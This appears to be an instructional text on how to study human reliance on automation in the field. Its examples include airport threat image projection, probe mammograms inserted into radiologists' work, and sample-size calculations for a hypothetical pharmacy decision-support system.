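Joseph Lyons and his colleagues, who studied pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS, proposed in 2018 that research on trust in military aviation should involve real operators, real tools and real consequences (R3). Donnot, Hauret and colleagues applied the idea to the French Air Force in *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*. They defined the real operators as fighter pilots, the real tool as the Rafale fighter, and the real consequences as those of the tactical situation. But they tested an AI route planner on fighter pilots in a simulated combat mission, so only the operators were real. Researchers who want to influence the design of a future cockpit often have to use simulation, because the real tool does not exist yet.

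In *Evaluating and Modeling Human-Machine Teaming and Trust in Automation while on the Road*, Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues (2019) describe the Air Force Academy's mobile laboratory in a 2017 Tesla Model X. They argue that a simulator cannot produce the full range of bodily responses, because nobody gets hurt after missing an alert. In the car, they record the driver's eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance, brain activity and facial expressions, as well as steering, braking and acceleration.

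One study follows drivers' trust over ten automated parking manoeuvres. In another, the automation either makes an error or works properly. The car then approaches a stop sign, which it could not detect at the time, and the researchers record when the driver intervenes. This is a good way to study a rare event because the failure is real and the researchers know where it will happen.

These were plans in a conference abstract, not results. The consequences in the car are real, but a driver who wears electrodes and eye-tracking glasses knows that she is in an experiment. Ten parking manoeuvres are also few compared with a year of ownership. Meeting all three R3 conditions doesn't guarantee a clear answer. The study of railway signallers by Balfe and colleagues met them but could not establish why some signallers intervened more than others.

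### What would count as failure

Before the field test begins, the researcher should write down which results would mean that the finding did not hold. A result that is "not statistically significant" isn't enough, because the study may have been too small to detect the effect. She first has to ask the hospital what size of difference would be too small to act on. If the answer is 5 percentage points, she could adopt the following rules.

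| Example of a 95% confidence interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 7 to 19 points | The finding holds |
| 1 to 4 points | The effect exists but is too small to matter |
| −11 to −3 points | The effect has reversed |
| −2 to 14 points | The study has not settled the question |

A finding can also fail in the field because another factor matters far more. To test for this, a researcher has to name that factor in advance, for example the number of pharmacists on the shift, and measure it too.

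Showing that an effect is absent takes a lot of data. Suppose the software makes no difference and the pharmacists overlook 15 per cent of the dangerous doses in both conditions. The researcher would need about 800 such doses in each condition for an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval falls below 5 points. One hospital is unlikely to supply that many, so she may have to combine data from several hospitals or accept a less precise estimate.

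### Choosing a field design

Before deciding whether to adopt the software, a hospital can run it silently, so that it checks every prescription but nobody sees the warnings. The hospital learns how often the software fails and how many dangerous doses pharmacists catch without it. Someone has to establish independently which doses were dangerous, for instance from patients' later records, because otherwise the hospital won't find the doses that both the software and the pharmacists missed. If half a year of silent running reveals ten failures in 100,000 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 5,000. Silent running can't show how pharmacists respond to the warnings, but it provides real failures to use in later tests.

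Staggered introduction suits an organisation that will install the system everywhere but can't do so at once. For example, eight hospitals might start using the software in pairs in January, April, July and October, in random order. The hospitals still waiting show what would have happened without it. By December, the first pair has used the software for almost a year and the last pair for less than three months, so researchers can also see whether pharmacists check less as they get used to it. With only eight hospitals, however, an unusual one can distort the result.

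If decisions are short and separate, researchers can randomise cases, as in the MASAI trial. Each pharmacist would see the software's warnings for a random half of her prescriptions. This design needs fewer sites because it compares each person's decisions with and without the warnings. But it is poor at detecting a gradual loss of skill, because everyone keeps practising without the software.

If the organisation has already installed the system, researchers can compare records from before and after, provided they also have records from a similar place without it. Suppose medication errors fall from 20 to 14 per 10,000 prescriptions at a hospital with the software, and from 21 to 18 at one without it. The first hospital's rate fell by 6 and the second's by 3, so the best estimate of the software's effect is a fall of 3. This assumes that both hospitals would otherwise have changed by the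 same amount, which is more believable if their figures moved together for several years beforehand. It also assumes that the software did not change which errors staff record.

If the system rarely fails, the researcher may have to add deliberate failures as embedded probes, because none of these designs makes failures more frequent.

### Threat image projection

Airports have used embedded probes for years in the form of threat image projection (TIP). The X-ray system adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. If the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, she learns immediately whether the item was projected. If so, she examines the bag's image again with the item removed. If not, the bag gets a further inspection. A message also appears when she misses a projected item, as Hofer and Schwaninger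 (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

Probe data can directly test laboratory findings such as the vigilance decrement. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of threat image projection (TIP) data from airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

A probe may not measure what happens with a real threat. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared 1.2 million probes with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The probes had been seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

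Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests, and those who scored higher on probes did better. The odds of success were about 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in probe score, which would raise a success rate of 79 per cent to about 85 per cent. An earlier study had found such a link in one data set but not in another.

The screeners caught a larger share of the probes than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of probes may catch a smaller share of real threats. Probes are therefore better for comparing people or conditions than for estimating how many threats get through. The hospital's researcher could use them with some confidence to test whether pharmacists miss more doses with the software than without it, but should be more cautious about the miss rate itself.

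Some probes are too easy to detect because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 threat image projection (TIP) images from their own airport. They judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for items projected among loose objects in a tray and 8 per cent for items projected onto a bag. A screener who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs. To estimate how much the flaws help, researchers can use a simulated task with real TIP images, such as the one Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger used in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*.

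Familiar probes cause a similar problem. Detection of probes rose over the four years of the study by Buser and colleagues, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year, so some may have stayed in use for a long time.

Threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags, can't measure false alarms when the system doesn't record why screeners stop bags. Screeners stop many real bags for good reasons, such as a bottle that is too large, and someone who suspected every bag would get a perfect score. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that inserting cases in laboratory breast screening shifted participants' threshold for reporting a tumour, with no convincing evidence that participants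 became better at telling tumours from normal tissue. A study that inserts test cases therefore needs harmless ones too, so that researchers can distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

Airports also use TIP partly to change how screeners behave. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so TIP makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback. The scores therefore describe how well screeners search bags with TIP, and screeners may do worse without it.

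### Probes in a breast-screening clinic

A hospital study came closer to testing a laboratory finding without changing the work much. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) asked whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms under fictitious names into the routine work of 14 radiologists. Half of the images showed cancer, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case.

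Nine months later, six of the 14 readers read all 100 cases, half of which were cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, whereas the clinic had missed 30 per cent of them. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The false-alarm rate for healthy women was lower in the clinic (20 per cent) than in the laboratory (27 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

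The extra misses in the clinic are consistent with laboratory experiments on rare targets. But the share of cancers, the setting and the consequences all changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues reply that lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic. They also point out that the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

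If the rarity of cancers only made the radiologists more reluctant to report one, their d′, which measures how well they tell cancers from healthy tissue, would be the same in the clinic and the laboratory. A rough calculation from the published error rates puts it at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that something besides reluctance was involved.

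### When the system fails once in 10,000 uses

Suppose the pharmacy software checks 200,000 prescriptions a year and fails on one in 10,000, which makes 20 failures a year. The researcher expects pharmacists to miss about 30 per cent of them and wants to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of failures she needs is:

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

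Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence, 0.3 and 0.7 are the expected shares of misses and catches, and 0.1 is the margin of error. At 20 failures a year, she would have to wait about four years.

If she adds one probe per 1,000 prescriptions, she will have 200 a year and reach 81 in about five months. But the pharmacists would then encounter eleven failures per 10,000 prescriptions instead of one. If this makes them more watchful, the study will underestimate how many failures they normally miss.

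The calculation also assumes that each failure is an independent observation. If every pharmacist gets five probes, a careless one may miss most of them and a careful one may miss none, so five probes given to one person provide less information about pharmacists in general than one probe given to each of five people. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of probes per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. With five probes each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the required sample rises from 81 probes to about 146. Collecting that many takes about nine months and 30 pharmacists.

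Adding more probes can't fully make up for having too few people. With ten pharmacists and a correlation of 0.2 between responses from the same pharmacist, even an unlimited number of probes would provide no more information than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent ones. The margin of error for pharmacists in general would never fall below about 13 percentage points.

The correlation is hard to guess, but airport data give some idea. In the first half-year of the study by Buser and colleagues, 93 probes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This implies a correlation of about 0.025 between two probes. If pharmacists were as alike as these screeners, 89 probes would be enough. A small pilot study would show which figure is closer.

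The researcher can test whether probes make people more watchful by varying how often they appear. She might randomly assign some pharmacists to one probe per 500 prescriptions and others to one per 2,000. Real failures add one per 10,000, so the first group encounters 21 failures per 10,000 prescriptions and the second group six. If both groups miss about the same share, vigilance probably doesn't depend much on the failure rate within this range. If the first group misses 20 per cent and the second 35 per cent, the miss rate without probes, at one failure per 10,000, is probably higher still. A third group with fewer probes would help to estimate the trend.

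This check requires more data than the original estimate. Detecting a difference between 20 and 35 per cent four times out of five takes about 136 probes in each group, even if the probes are independent. Collecting them would require pharmacists to check 340,000 prescriptions, which would take 1.7 years. A single hospital may therefore do better with one low probe rate, comparing the results with the few real failures that occur in the meantime, although that comparison could reveal only a very large discrepancy.

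A pharmacist who is told about every probe quickly notices how common they are. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists learned that a case was a probe only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, so they never heard about the ones they missed. This suits a study of normal vigilance better than the immediate feedback in TIP, though the researcher should tell people afterwards what they missed.

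### Consent and safety

People can consent to probes without knowing when the probes will come. All 14 radiologists in the breast-screening study gave written consent, and an ethics board approved the study. Knowing that probes exist may make people more careful at first, so the researcher could ask for consent some weeks before the first probe and check whether the miss rate changes over time.

The consent form should say who will see individual results. In the European Union, screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold must do extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Pharmacists who expect the same might check everything twice during the study or warn one another about probes. Five probes are also too few to judge an individual. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between probes, the reliability of a person's score would be only about 0.56,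 while Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

No probe may lead to real treatment. Evans and colleagues kept their fictitious patients out of the official reports. In the pharmacy, the system should cancel a fictitious prescription before anyone prepares the drug, even if the pharmacist approves it. The researcher should also limit the number of probes per shift, suspend them in an emergency, and agree in advance on when to stop the study.

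People may also start to mistake real problems for tests. At one probe per 1,000 prescriptions, ten out of every eleven failures are probes, so a pharmacist may come to assume that any strange dose is one. Similarly, Buser and colleagues suggest that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected item. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items, so that screeners keep expecting actual threats.

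Some failures are too dangerous to stage in the field and have to be studied in a simulator. For example, nobody should disable a fighter's collision avoidance system in flight to find out whether the pilot notices.

### Records and software updates

The researcher needs to know what the system displayed for each case, what the person did and when, and what turned out to be true. Before the study begins, she should secure access to these records and the right to publish an unwelcome result. A hospital, for example, may keep only the final decision on each prescription and overwrite the warning that preceded it. Researchers could study wrong risk scores in Allegheny County because they could compare the scores call workers had seen with the correct ones.

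The records should also include the software version, because the supplier may change the system during the study. If the supplier agrees, the hospital can postpone optional updates until the study ends, but it should install safety fixes immediately, even if they affect the study. Some AI systems run on the supplier's computers and can change without notice. To detect this, the researcher can run the same set of prescriptions through the system every week and check whether its answers change.

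Results from before and after a major update belong to two different systems. If the update comes halfway through the 81 failures, each half gives the miss rate only to within about 14 percentage points. Combining the halves is reasonable if the update changed only the colour of a button, but not if it changed which doses the software overlooks. The researcher should decide beforehand which kinds of change would require a separate analysis, since she might otherwise choose whichever analysis gives the clearer result.

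The probes may also need replacing, because some may test pharmacists on failures that the new version no longer makes. Running the new version silently for a few weeks before the update can provide some current failures to use instead. If several hospitals take part, they can install the update at different times in random order, so that researchers can compare pharmacists using the new version with those still using the old one.
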